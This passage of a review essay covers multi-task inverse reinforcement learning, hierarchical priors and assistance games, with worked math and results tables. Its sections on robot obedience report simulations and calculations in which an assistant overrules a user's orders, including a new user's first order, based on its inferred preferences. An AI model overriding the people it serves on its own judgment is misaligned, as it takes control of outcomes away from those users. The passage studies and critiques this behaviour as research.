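$$\log P(D_i \mid \theta_i) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta_i - \bar\theta\rVert^2,$$

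where $\bar\theta$ is the average of the current estimates. This is equivalent to a bell-curve prior centred on $\bar\theta$, which gets narrower as $\lambda$ grows. Because the method uses a single estimate of $\bar\theta$, it is closer to empirical Bayes than to a full hierarchical prior. In return it is much faster than sampling.

One simulation used three known reward functions on a 9-by-9 grid containing gold, silver, grass, dirt and lava. One agent valued silver, one valued gold and one valued both, while all three had the same rewards for everything else. The system received 1,000 recordings from each of two agents and only a few from the third. It had to learn a separate reward for every cell without knowing what the cell contained.

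With two recordings from the third agent, plus those from the other agents, the method found a near-optimal plan in all five runs. Inference from the third agent's recordings alone needed at least 50 in every run. Pooling all the recordings under one reward function worked for the agent that liked both metals, but never earned a positive total for either of the others. Every method failed when it had no recordings from an agent that liked only one metal.

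Gleave and Habryka also varied the strength of the prior. When recordings were scarce, results varied a lot between runs with both $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 1$, this was probably because such a strong prior made the system too sensitive to what it had seen the other agents do. The middle value, 0.1, worked best. After about 20 recordings all three values gave near-optimal plans, so the strength of the prior mattered mainly when the system had barely observed an agent, which is also when an assistant most needs its prior.

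A version with neural networks did worse. Gleave and Habryka tested it on a simulated car that had to climb to the correct flag of two. It succeeded when the correct flag was always on the same side. When the side changed at random, even the basic single-task method failed to learn reliably from 100 recordings. The multi-task version failed too, since sharing information between tasks can't help much if the system learns little from any of them.

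Arora and colleagues returned to separate types but replaced the sampler with a single optimization problem. Their objective favours few types and keeps the predicted behaviour within each type as random as the data allow. They objected to applying softmax to each action in turn, because the probability of a sequence of actions then depends on how many decision points it passes through.

They planted the two onion-sorting techniques in a simulated robot arm. Their method had a lower value loss than Choi and Kim's, and 64 recordings were enough to make the loss very low. It found two types in most runs but only one in a few. They then had the arm sort a batch with 12 blemished onions:

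| Source of the reward function | Blemished onions removed by close inspection | Blemished onions removed after rolling |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 4 | 8 |
| Arora and colleagues' method | 3 | 6 |
| Choi and Kim's method | 2 | 5 |

The close-inspection arm sometimes picked up and put down the same onion repeatedly because the system had learned too small a weight for the feature that marked onions as already inspected. Average loss can look good even when one wrong weight makes a robot keep repeating the same actions.

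### Two types recovered, three types confused

The July 2026 study *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* built on Choi and Kim's model from more than a decade earlier. It used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured objects and 16 yes-or-no features. One type of agent preferred to be near red objects and away from blue ones, and the other preferred the reverse. The system received ten 20-step recordings of each type.

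After 500 sweeps, the sampler had found two types and assigned every recording correctly, for an agreement score of 1.00. A baseline that fitted one reward function put every recording in one group, so it necessarily scored 0.00.

The rewards themselves were recovered much less accurately. The researchers scaled each vector of feature weights to length one and found an average distance of 1.355 between the true and recovered vectors. Two vectors at right angles, which have nothing in common, are 1.414 apart. The baseline did slightly better, at 1.194. The 1.355 average is inconsistent with the study's description of the important weights as accurately recovered and the others as close to zero, which would put the recovered vectors close to the true ones. Different weights can lead to the same behaviour, so a value loss would have been more informative, but the study doesn't report one.

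The concentration parameter was $\alpha = 5$. For 20 recordings, this Dirichlet process prior gives an expected 8.5 or so types, and a probability of only about 1 in 2,400 that there are exactly two. The data must therefore have been strong enough to outweigh the prior. The researchers chose $\alpha$ because it worked in their tests, not because they expected so many types. An assistant that kept the same value would still assign its next user a 20% chance of being a new type, even though the population contains only two. It would also keep asking new users for longer than it would with a smaller $\alpha$, as in the earlier example of a harmful action.

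The study did test other values of $\alpha$ on the two-type problem, but with one random seed and shorter runs:

| $\alpha$ | Sweeps | Types found | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 or 5 | 300 | 3 | 0.46 |
| 7 | 300 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 300 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 5 (main run) | 500 | 2 | 1.00 |

With a single seed, we can't tell whether 7 is a better setting than 5 or whether that run was lucky. The researchers attribute the difference between 0.46 and 1.00 at $\alpha = 5$ to the extra 200 sweeps, but a run of only 100 sweeps elsewhere in the study scored 0.80. A sampler that had converged to the posterior would not vary this much, so some of these results probably reflect where the sampler happened to be when it stopped.

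The third type of agent liked black objects and avoided green ones. With 30 recordings, the expected number of types under the prior is about 10.2. The agreement score fell to 0.58, and raising $\alpha$ as high as 15 didn't improve it. The researchers then noticed that their grid contained no blue objects, so the agent that liked blue could only avoid red, and much of its behaviour looked like that of the agent that liked black. Only one of the 20 random grids they searched had red, blue and black objects, but the score on that grid was 0.48.

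According to the study's abstract, the sampler identified the correct number of types in all runs, but the detailed results support this less strongly. On the second grid, the sampler reached the correct number, three, between sweeps 150 and 250 but did not settle on it, because it repeatedly merged the agents that liked blue with those that liked black.

The study also divided the sampler's work among several processors. Eight processors made it 4.8 times as fast, but the agreement score fell to 0.14. Each processor adjusted the reward functions separately, and the program that combined their results treated two types as different if any weight differed by more than a millionth. With 16 processors, it counted 16 to 18 types of people when there were only two. Letting one processor update all the reward functions is a known fix for this programming problem.

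### Larger tasks and groups with no separate preference

Grids are small enough for a system to calculate the best plan thousands of times. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most methods for inferring several reward functions still work only with discrete states. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) tried larger tasks in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using five simulated robots that reach, push, walk, hop or run. Each robot had three or six planted types of behaviour, with 100 recordings of each.

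The experiments included a later version of Michini and How's method. One sweep with full planning would have taken about 50 hours, so the experiments used a simpler version without planning. Its agreement score was 0.00 on four of the robots and 0.04 on the fifth, and for two of the robots it put every recording in a single group. This shows how hard the method is to scale up, but not that a Dirichlet process is the wrong prior, because the simpler version removed the part that links rewards to long-term behaviour.

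Another method needed to know the number of types in advance. On the hopping robot, which had three types, it scored 1.00 when set to use three, 0.36 with six and 0.13 with twelve. In Choi and Kim's test, by contrast, a mixture with room for six types did better than one with room for three. Spare types are harmless only if a method can leave them empty, which Choi and Kim's mixture could do and this method could not.

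Mone and colleagues proposed grouping recordings by how similar the movements are, then inferring a reward function for each group. This gave perfect agreement on three robots and 0.81 on the walking robot. On the reaching arm, the method found twelve groups, although the researchers had built in only six reward functions, because the arm can reach the same point with its elbow up or down and the method separated the two postures.

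They count this as an advantage, because an operator can choose a posture. But it misrepresents what the demonstrator wanted. The planted rewards depended on the position of the fingertip and not on the elbow, yet the reward function inferred for each group penalized the other posture. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst, the inferred rewards were 0.71 from the planted ones. Combining the reward functions for the two postures reduced this distance to 0.54. An assistant could similarly conclude that a user who happens to take one of two equally good routes dislikes the other.

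### Assumptions that planted rewards leave untested

In most of these experiments, the simulated agents made mistakes in roughly the way the system's choice model predicted, and their rewards lay within the support of its prior. Success therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, and that a computer can carry out the calculation. The failures are more informative, because a system that confuses three types of agent that all follow its choice model is unlikely to do better with people who don't.

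Levine and colleagues also had people drive in their police simulation. The Gaussian process did about as well as it had with simulated drivers, which they took as a sign that their choice model describes human mistakes reasonably well. But the people were demonstrating a rule the researchers had chosen, and the system had features for everything in that rule. Real drivers also have preferences that nobody has specified.

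Researchers could easily extend such tests by deliberately removing a feature. In the police simulation, they could delete the distance to police cars and see what the system inferred. The system would see a driver slow down for no visible reason and have to treat this as carelessness or a mild dislike of speed. It would then drive too slowly on roads without police and too fast near police. Because the researchers set the true reward, they could measure that loss exactly. They could also check whether the system was uncertain enough to ask for guidance.

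## Simulated assistants that choose whether to obey

A system that has inferred its user's preferences fairly well can still act on them badly, for instance by overruling the user when it shouldn't. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated an assistance game in which a human orders a robot to take one of ten actions, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. The human sometimes gives a poor order.

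### Obedience and the advantage of inferring

Let $o_n$ be the human's $n$-th order and $a_n$ what the robot does. Milli and colleagues track two quantities:

$$O_n = P(a_n = o_n), \qquad A_n = \mathbb{E}[R(a_n) - R(o_n)].$$

The first is obedience, and the second is the "autonomy advantage", the extra reward the robot earns by acting on what it has inferred instead of doing as it is told. This differs from the incentive to defer, Δ, which compared waiting for the human with acting alone. A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero, so any gain requires some disobedience.

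If a robot's model is correct and it picks the best action under its average reward function, it never does worse, on average, than an obedient robot. The first robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, as it learns, the share of orders it obeys falls to the share that are best.

In each simulated episode, the human has ten reward weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. At every step, the ten actions get new feature values, also standard normal, and the human chooses an order by the softmax formula with $\beta = 0.5$. (Milli and colleagues write the reciprocal, 2.) On average, the best action is worth about 4.7 and the ordered one about 3.3, so the robot's advantage can't exceed about 1.4. Its advantage rose towards this limit over 100 steps. The human orders the best action only about half the time, so a robot that has learned the weights exactly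 disobeys about half its orders.

Milli and colleagues also varied the human's reliability, from $\beta = 1$ down to 0.1, over up to 500 steps. The robot can gain more when the human is less reliable, with a maximum of about 3.9 at $\beta = 0.1$, but it takes longer to reach that maximum because each order carries less information.

### The first order from a new user

Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that used maximum likelihood, choosing the weights that made the past orders most probable and ignoring any prior. Such a robot follows the first order whenever some reward function would make that order best. They proved that it follows the first order whenever any other robot that acts on an inferred reward function would.

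A robot that uses a prior offers no such guarantee, since a strong enough prior outweighs a single order. The proof relies on specially constructed priors, but an ordinary hierarchical prior can also outweigh an order. For example, the assistant described earlier has a uniform hyperprior over the share of users who prefer short answers. If its first $M$ users all preferred them, its prior probability that the next user does too is $(M+1)/(M+2)$. If that user orders a long answer, and users give the right order 80% of the time, the assistant overrules the order when this prior is above 0.8, which happens once $M$ is more than three. With four earlier users, the probability that the user prefers a short answer is still 56% after the order. A second order for a long answer would lead the assistant to give one.

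Overruling the order is more likely to be right if the new user comes from the same population, but whether the assistant does so depends on how reliable it thinks people are. If it put their reliability at 95%, it would need 19 unanimous users before it ignored the next one's first order. Maximum likelihood avoids this dependence because a wrong $\beta$ only rescales the estimated weights and leaves their ranking of actions unchanged. However, an assistant that uses maximum likelihood learns nothing from other people.

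### Too few features, or too many

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a model with 1 to 20 features, while the human's preferences always depended on 10. Extra features did little harm. They made the robot more obedient than the correct model would have, but it still did better than a robot that simply followed orders. Missing features made it less obedient, and it could then do worse than the robot that followed orders.

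The settings of the simulation imply roughly where the advantage ends up once the robot has seen very many orders:

| Features the robot can see, out of ten | Long-run advantage over obeying |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2.1 |
| 3 | −0.9 |
| 5 | −0.1 |
| 7 | +0.6 |
| 10 | +1.4 |

The more features a robot's model is missing, the more likely the robot is to disobey even the first order. A robot that sees only one feature can explain an order only if the ordered action has the highest or lowest value on that feature. Two of the ten actions qualify, so it follows the first order slightly more than a fifth of the time. With ten or more features, each of the ten actions is best under some set of weights, so the robot always follows the first order.

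Milli and colleagues turned this pattern into a test for missing features. It starts with a period of blind obedience, which is a simple case of what they call policy mixing, or combining a robot's own policy with one that always obeys:

1. The robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever it has inferred.
2. For each of these orders, it checks whether a robot that had seen only that order would have followed it.
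3. If the answer is nearly always yes, the robot starts acting on its inferences. If not, it keeps obeying.

When features were missing, this robot earned more than one that trusted its model from the start, and with the full set it did just as well. But the test can fail to detect a missing feature. If the robot sees nine of the ten features, the ten actions are the corners of a shape, and each corner is the best choice under some weighting of those features, so every order passes the test. Missing one feature does little harm in this simulation because each matters about equally on average. The test could also miss a feature that rarely varies but matters enormously when it does, such as violent braking, if all ten orders were given on quiet roads. Carey's faulty robot had the right features with the wrong sign, an error that a test for missing features isn't designed to find.

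### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Designers often write a robot's reward function, and the robot can be too obedient to that as well. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Alice doesn't think about lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it, and the robot drives into lava when it later encounters some.

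Their remedy is to treat the written reward function as an observation about what Alice wants, made with particular surroundings in mind. They assume that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If $w$ stands for the true weights and $\tilde\phi$ for the average feature totals that the written function produces in training, then

$$P(w \mid \text{written reward}) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

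where $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward function Alice could have written. With no lava in training, the total for lava is zero whatever Alice writes. The weight on lava then drops out of both the exponential and $Z(w)$, so the written function provides no direct evidence about it, and the robot is left with its prior.

The robot can be uncertain about lava and still drive into it if it maximizes expected reward. Suppose its prior for the lava weight is uniform between −1 and 1. The average is zero, so the robot treats lava as neutral ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used a planner that draws several sets of weights from the posterior and scores each square by the lowest reward that any of them gives it. With ten draws from that uniform prior, the lowest lava weight averages about −0.8, which is enough to make a modest detour worthwhile.

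Planning for the worst case needs a reference point because adding a constant to all the rewards in one draw can change which draw counts as the worst, though it has no effect on a comparison of averages. The average features seen in training worked best of the reference points tested, and using them in effect makes the robot prefer routes that resemble familiar ones. Taking the worst case separately at each step was also more robust than taking it once for the whole route, because no single draw then had to assign low rewards to every kind of terrain.

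The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a lava indicator that had never been active in training. In another, two sensors' readings had always matched in training but differed on lava, which one sensor registered as the target. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava in both versions, while a robot that took the written reward literally often did not. The cautious robot also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava indicator. Both robots did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. For the literal robot, this was because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot faced a harder inference, because the labels are not a weighted sum of the measurements and it had to find weights on the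 measurements that explained the same behaviour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. They expected that an uncertain robot would do better to ask the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up this idea, again assuming a prior over true rewards, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combined it with cautious planning. A hierarchical prior could also help, though these studies did not try one. If a hundred other designers had penalized lava and rewarded gold, a robot that learned from them could tell the two apart before asking anybody.

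A system's rule for acting on its beliefs can matter as much as the beliefs. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compared two rules that start from the same probabilities over a person's goals. The first takes the action with the lowest expected cost, and the second draws a goal at random from the posterior and pursues it. The first was safer when the best plan for the most likely goal would make another likely goal unreachable. But in a problem where the system had inferred the wrong goal, the first rule failed and the second sometimes helped. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) instead trains a network to decide how much control to take from the person, given the system's beliefs and the situation.

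### Ten to the four hundred possible houses

Assistance games stayed small for years because planning under uncertainty about the reward takes a lot of computation. *AssistanceZero* moved them to a version of Minecraft in which a person builds a house and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. More than $10^{400}$ houses are possible. Each correct block earns 1 point and each mistake loses 1.

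The prior comes from a collection of houses that people had built freely. Each training game uses one of these houses, and a neural network learns to predict which type of block belongs in each position, given what has happened so far. A search procedure uses these predictions to plan the assistant's actions, which can include waiting but not asking questions. If the network gives a block probability $p$ of being right, placing it has an immediate expected value of $2p - 1$, which is positive only when $p$ is above one half.

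An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Its best version built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for the new method. It would still score well on obedience alone, since it rarely did anything its user didn't want.

The researchers also trained assistants in two ways that resemble the training of language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, and the other then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. They tested all three on unfamiliar houses with a simulated builder:

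| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house under four conditions: alone, with the imitating assistant, with the assistance-game assistant, and with a human expert. They rated the imitating assistant 1.7 out of 5, the assistance-game assistant 3.1, and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone, and particularly liked how it handled corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others of the same kind. The comparison is somewhat lopsided because the imitating assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help. The researchers did not test full reinforcement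 learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings, because it was hard to apply to this game.

*AssistanceZero* also provides evidence against the usual softmax model of human choice, which treats people as noisily rational. A simulated builder close to that ideal finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. It also predicted people's actions far less accurately than models that learned from recordings. The best assistants were trained with a simulated builder that combined imitation of real people with planning and finished 44% in five minutes. For this task, at least, a good prior over houses would have been of limited use with a softmax model of the builder.

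The network that learned the prior tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers penalized it for departing from its earlier predictions. Without that penalty, the assistant did 18% of the building work instead of 25%.

### How close to optimal an assistant can learn to be

Two papers from July 2026 study what is achievable in principle. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly. In each round, the human has one of finitely many preferences, which may differ from the previous round's, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. The performance measure is "assistance regret", the gap between the total reward the pair earns and the total that the best fixed pair of strategies in hindsight would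 have earned.

The assistant's strategy is like a menu that lists one response to each human action, and the human picks the line that best suits the current preference. Finding the best menu is hard because there are so many possibilities. With ten preferences and ten actions on each side, there are $10^{20}$ pairs of strategies. But adding a line to a menu helps less than adding the same line to a shorter menu, and algorithms can exploit these diminishing returns. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for both players that guarantee a fraction $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best total, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which would mean efficient randomized algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

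Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall grows as $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the average per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two agree in advance on a code that lets the human signal a change of strategy, the total grows as $T^{1/2}$, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds.

The 63% limit applies to the hardest cases, so an assistant may do much better on ordinary ones. The guarantee requires the human to follow a particular learning algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after every round, which a real assistant seldom does. The assistant uses no prior and has no separate option in the game to stop and ask.

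Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a way for one human action to settle the goal, and showed how badly an ordinary system can do without it. In their example a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each. One possible goal, a wide shape, needs both new blocks at the side. The other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot assumes that the person acts as though alone. Somebody who wants the wide shape must then place a block at the side, while somebody who wants the L does so half the time. If the robot's prior for the wide shape is $b$ and the person places a block at the side, the posterior is

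$$\frac{b}{b + (1-b)/2} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

When $b$ is below one third, this is below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the L. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot infers that they want the L and completes it. A person who wants the wide shape cannot get it, however rational the robot believes people to be.

With a hierarchical prior, the robot reaches this state quickly. Under a uniform hyperprior, after $M$ earlier users who all wanted the L, $b$ is $1/(M+2)$. Two such users bring $b$ down to one quarter, and the third user can no longer get the wide shape.

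Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead expects people to choose actions that inform it. It assumes that someone who wants the L would avoid confusion by placing a block on top, so it takes a block at the side to mean the wide shape. In the limit where the human is fully rational, one action makes the robot certain, whatever its prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this is optimal when each goal has its own signalling action and the human loses nothing by signalling.

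The result depends on people signalling. Suppose 20% of users want the wide shape and everyone acts as though they were working alone. The ordinary robot fails that 20%. The new one misreads the half of the L-builders who start at the side, which is 40% of all users. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts like this, and reply that such a robot at least responds to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. Users who had learned the convention would have that control, but a first-time user might not.

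### Where the priors come from

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), an early study, came closest to learning a prior from use. Its assistant estimated how often the user pursued each of a finite list of goals, such as opening a particular folder. For a simplified version of the problem, Fern and colleagues proved that a simple assistant misses, on average, no more chances to help than the entropy of the goal distribution in bits. That limit is 10 for 1,024 equally likely folders, and 3 if the assistant knows that the user opens only eight of them, equally often.

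| Study | Possible preferences | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Fern and colleagues | Finite list of goals | Frequencies learned from use |
| Milli and colleagues | Weights on features | None in the main simulations; a fixed bell curve generates the weights |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Weights on features | Fixed |
| *AssistanceZero* | Over $10^{400}$ houses | Learned from many example houses, then fixed |
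| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | Finite list | None |
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | Finite list, two in the example | Fixed, with several values tried |

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) objects that nobody can list the goals of an open-ended conversation in advance. Its assistant lists possible goals in ordinary language, assigns them probabilities, revises the list as the conversation goes on, and uses it to decide whether to act or ask a question.

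None of these studies tests a full hierarchical prior. *AssistanceZero* is the closest in scale, but its network learns one distribution of houses and doesn't represent uncertainty about it. Every game starts afresh, so what one person builds has no effect on how the assistant treats the next. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with a robot that could defer, but the robot inferred each person's preferences from that person's choices alone.

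There is therefore no direct evidence, even from simulations, on how hierarchical priors affect deference. The earlier calculation, in which an assistant stops asking after 22 unanimous users, follows from its assumptions, but no experiment here tests how a working system behaves in that position. Researchers could build such an experiment from existing parts. They could simulate a population with one rare type of user, let a Dirichlet process learn from a growing number of users, and record how often the assistant follows the first order from a user of the rare type.

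## Experiments with people teaching robots and devices

An experiment with people tests the choice model as well as the prior, because people make mistakes that no researcher has programmed.

In many of these experiments, people compare options instead of demonstrating what they want. One reason, according to Bıyık and colleagues, is that research on autonomous driving suggests people want a car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that learned only from its owner's driving would copy a style that the owner dislikes as a passenger.

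### A target in the middle of the range

Bıyık and colleagues had ten people teach a robot arm to play a version of mini-golf with eight targets. Each person gave the targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot didn't know the scores or where the targets were. It could vary only the speed and angle of its shots, and it learned by showing the person two shots and asking which was better.

A linear reward function for this task has the form

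$$R = w_1 \times \text{speed} + w_2 \times \text{angle}.$$

If $w_1$ is positive, a faster shot is better at every angle, and if $w_1$ is negative, a slower one is. The same goes for the angle, so the best shot always lies at a corner of the robot's range, such as the hardest possible shot as far left as possible. Suppose somebody's favourite target needs a medium speed. At the right angle, that person prefers medium to slow and medium to fast, but no value of $w_1$ fits both choices, so a linear model has to treat one of them as a mistake. A Gaussian process on the same two inputs can put a peak anywhere. A linear model could also represent this preference with different features, such as the ball's distance from each target, but then the designer would have to know where the targets were.

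Each person answered 50 questions, 15 for each of three methods and five random ones that the researchers kept for testing. The robot then played the best shot according to each method, and the person rated it from 1 to 9:

| Prior | Questions | Test choices predicted | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Chosen by the robot | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Linear | Chosen by the robot | 0.62 | 3.4 |
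| Gaussian process | Random | 0.62 | 5.1 |

The first method's lead was statistically significant on both measures. The accuracies come from only 50 test choices, with 37 correct predictions against 31. The ratings are stronger evidence about the prior, because the linear method did badly in the way the algebra predicts. It occasionally received a high rating when a person's favourite target was near the edge, and generally failed otherwise.

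With random questions, the Gaussian process predicted no better than the linear model did with chosen ones. So a flexible prior was not enough by itself when the robot could ask only 15 questions. Bıyık and colleagues picked each question to maximize its expected information gain,

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_R\left[H(\text{answer} \mid R)\right],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is small when the person would find the question easy. With two almost identical shots, the robot can't predict the answer, but it couldn't do so even if it knew the reward function, and the gain is $1 - 1 = 0$. Now suppose that half the plausible reward functions make the person pick the first shot 95% of the time, and the other half make them pick the second 95% of the time. The gain is then $1 - 0.29 = 0.71$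 bits.

The prior also affects which questions the robot asks. With the linear model, the robot asked only about the edges of the range, so people rarely had a chance to show that they preferred the middle. In simulations where the true reward was linear, the linear model learned it with fewer questions, but the more flexible Gaussian process caught up.

The golf robot started from scratch with each person. With a hierarchical prior, it could have learned the target locations from the first few players, since they were the same for everyone, and then asked the next player only how they ranked the targets.

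### When no hypothesis explains a push

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studied a robot that, unlike the golf robot, lacked an input it needed. In the paper's example, a robot carries a cup, and someone pushes its arm away because the arm is too close to them. The robot has no feature for its distance from people, but it does measure its distance from the table. Because the push also moves the arm slightly nearer the table, a robot using an ordinary learning rule infers that the person wants the cup lower.

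The robot gives each feature a weight and plans the path with the lowest weighted total. After a push, it changes the weights to

$$w' = w - a\,p\,(f_{\text{push}} - f_{\text{plan}}),$$

where $f_{\text{plan}}$ and $f_{\text{push}}$ are the feature totals of the path before and after the push, and $a$ is the step size. The ordinary rule sets $p = 1$. Bobu and colleagues instead made $p$ the probability that the person meant to correct something the robot knows about. At $p = 0$ the robot learns nothing from the push.

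They estimated $p$ from the person's effort. Somebody who wants the cup lower will push more or less straight down. Somebody who pushes mostly sideways has used much more force than it takes to lower the cup, and probably wants something else. Let $u$ be the push, $u^*$ the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and $k$ the number of joints. Then

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

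is the $\beta$ that makes the push most probable, under a choice model that penalizes wasted force. Take an arm with seven joints and a push whose squared size is 4. If the weakest sufficient push has a squared size of 3.5, $\hat\beta$ is 7. If it is only 0.5, $\hat\beta$ is 1. To turn $\hat\beta$ into a probability, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people whom they had told which feature to correct. The estimates were significantly higher when the robot knew about that feature.

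Estimating $\beta$ would also have helped the earlier assistant that misread a user with mixed tastes. After 56 short choices out of 100, that assistant favoured "prefers short" by 17 million to 1, assuming the user was 80% reliable. If it had estimated the user's reliability from those choices, it would have arrived at 56%, and the odds would have been about 18 to 1. It would still have had no correct hypothesis, but it would have been much less sure of the wrong one.

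In the main study, 12 people aged 18 to 30 corrected a robot arm that carried a cup either too high above the table or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot had a feature for what was wrong. Each person tried both learning rules without knowing how they worked. The robot that estimated $p$ ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour when the feature was missing, and the two rules did not differ significantly when it was present, so the extra caution did no detectable harm.

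Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious rule. They did not rate the robot significantly higher for understanding them or completing the task. This makes sense because the rule stops the robot from learning the wrong thing but can't supply the missing feature. If the robot dismisses a push, it keeps its old plan, and the person has to push again next time.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) reported the same user study and added a test with complete demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. For each demonstration, the robot calculated a joint posterior over feature weights and $\beta$. Its features included the distances to the table and the laptop, but not to the person.

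| What people tried to do | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|
| Keep away from the laptop | The right weights with high confidence, in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep away from their own body | Low confidence in every hypothesis |
| The same, from another starting point | In some demonstrations, high confidence that they were avoiding the laptop |
| Stay close to the table | An unclear answer from one demonstration, the right one from all 12 |

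The third row shows how the method can fail. Some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so a wrong explanation fit them well. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often with richer sets of hypotheses, because one of them will usually fit any single demonstration. Widening a prior's support therefore makes it harder to notice which hypotheses are still missing, at least until people have given many varied demonstrations.

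In the fourth case the robot had the right feature, but it added up the distance to the table at every point on the path. The best path by that measure drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which seems more natural, so the robot classed their demonstrations as careless.

Two people came too close to the laptop in their demonstrations, so when the robot pooled all 12 demonstrations, its most probable value of $\beta$ was about 1, compared with about 100 for one of the best demonstrations alone. With a hierarchical prior that gave each person a separate $\beta$, the robot could have stayed confident about the other ten.

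### Starting from other listeners' preferences

The robot studies learned each participant's preferences from scratch. *Multi-Task Preference Learning with an Application to Hearing-Aid Personalization* (Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes, 2009) instead used earlier people's choices to form a prior for the next person. Its data came from 14 people with normal hearing and 18 with impaired hearing, who each made 576 choices between two versions of a sound. *Predicting preference judgments of individual normal and hearing-impaired listeners with Gaussian processes* (Groot, Heskes and colleagues, 2011) describes what appear to be the same recordings as spoken sentences with three kinds of distortion, each at eight levels.

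Birlutiu and colleagues wrote each listener's utility function as a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the sounds. They assumed that the listeners' weights came from one normal distribution with unknown mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and put a hyperprior on both. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It first uses the current $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as the prior for every listener and calculates each listener's posterior mean $m_j$ and covariance $V_j$. It then updates the prior:

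$$\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j m_j, \qquad \Sigma \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_j V_j + \frac{1}{M}\sum_j (m_j - \mu)(m_j - \mu)^\top.$$

$\Sigma$ combines uncertainty about the individual listeners with how much they differ. If three listeners have estimated weights of 1, 2 and 3 for some feature, each with variance 0.5, the updated prior has mean 2 and variance $0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17$. The hyperprior adds a correction to $\Sigma$ that counts for about as much as one extra listener.

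This is empirical Bayes, so a new listener's prior doesn't account for uncertainty about $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. With 24 distinct sounds, for example, $\Sigma$ would have 300 separate entries, which the system would have to estimate from 13 or 17 other listeners. The prior could easily be overconfident, but Birlutiu and colleagues scored only whether its predictions were right.

They left out one listener at a time, learned the prior from the rest of that listener's group, and compared it with a flat prior. The learned prior predicted significantly better when the system had seen only a few of the new listener's choices, and the difference shrank as it saw more. They didn't report how many comparisons the learned prior saved. They plotted how often the two models disagreed and how often the hierarchical one was then right. When two models disagree about a choice between two options, exactly one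 is right, so if they disagree on a share $d$ of choices and the hierarchical model is right on a share $c$ of those, its accuracy is higher by

$$d\,(2c - 1).$$

The plot scales stop at 15% for $d$ and 80% for $c$, which suggests that the gain never exceeded about 9 percentage points.

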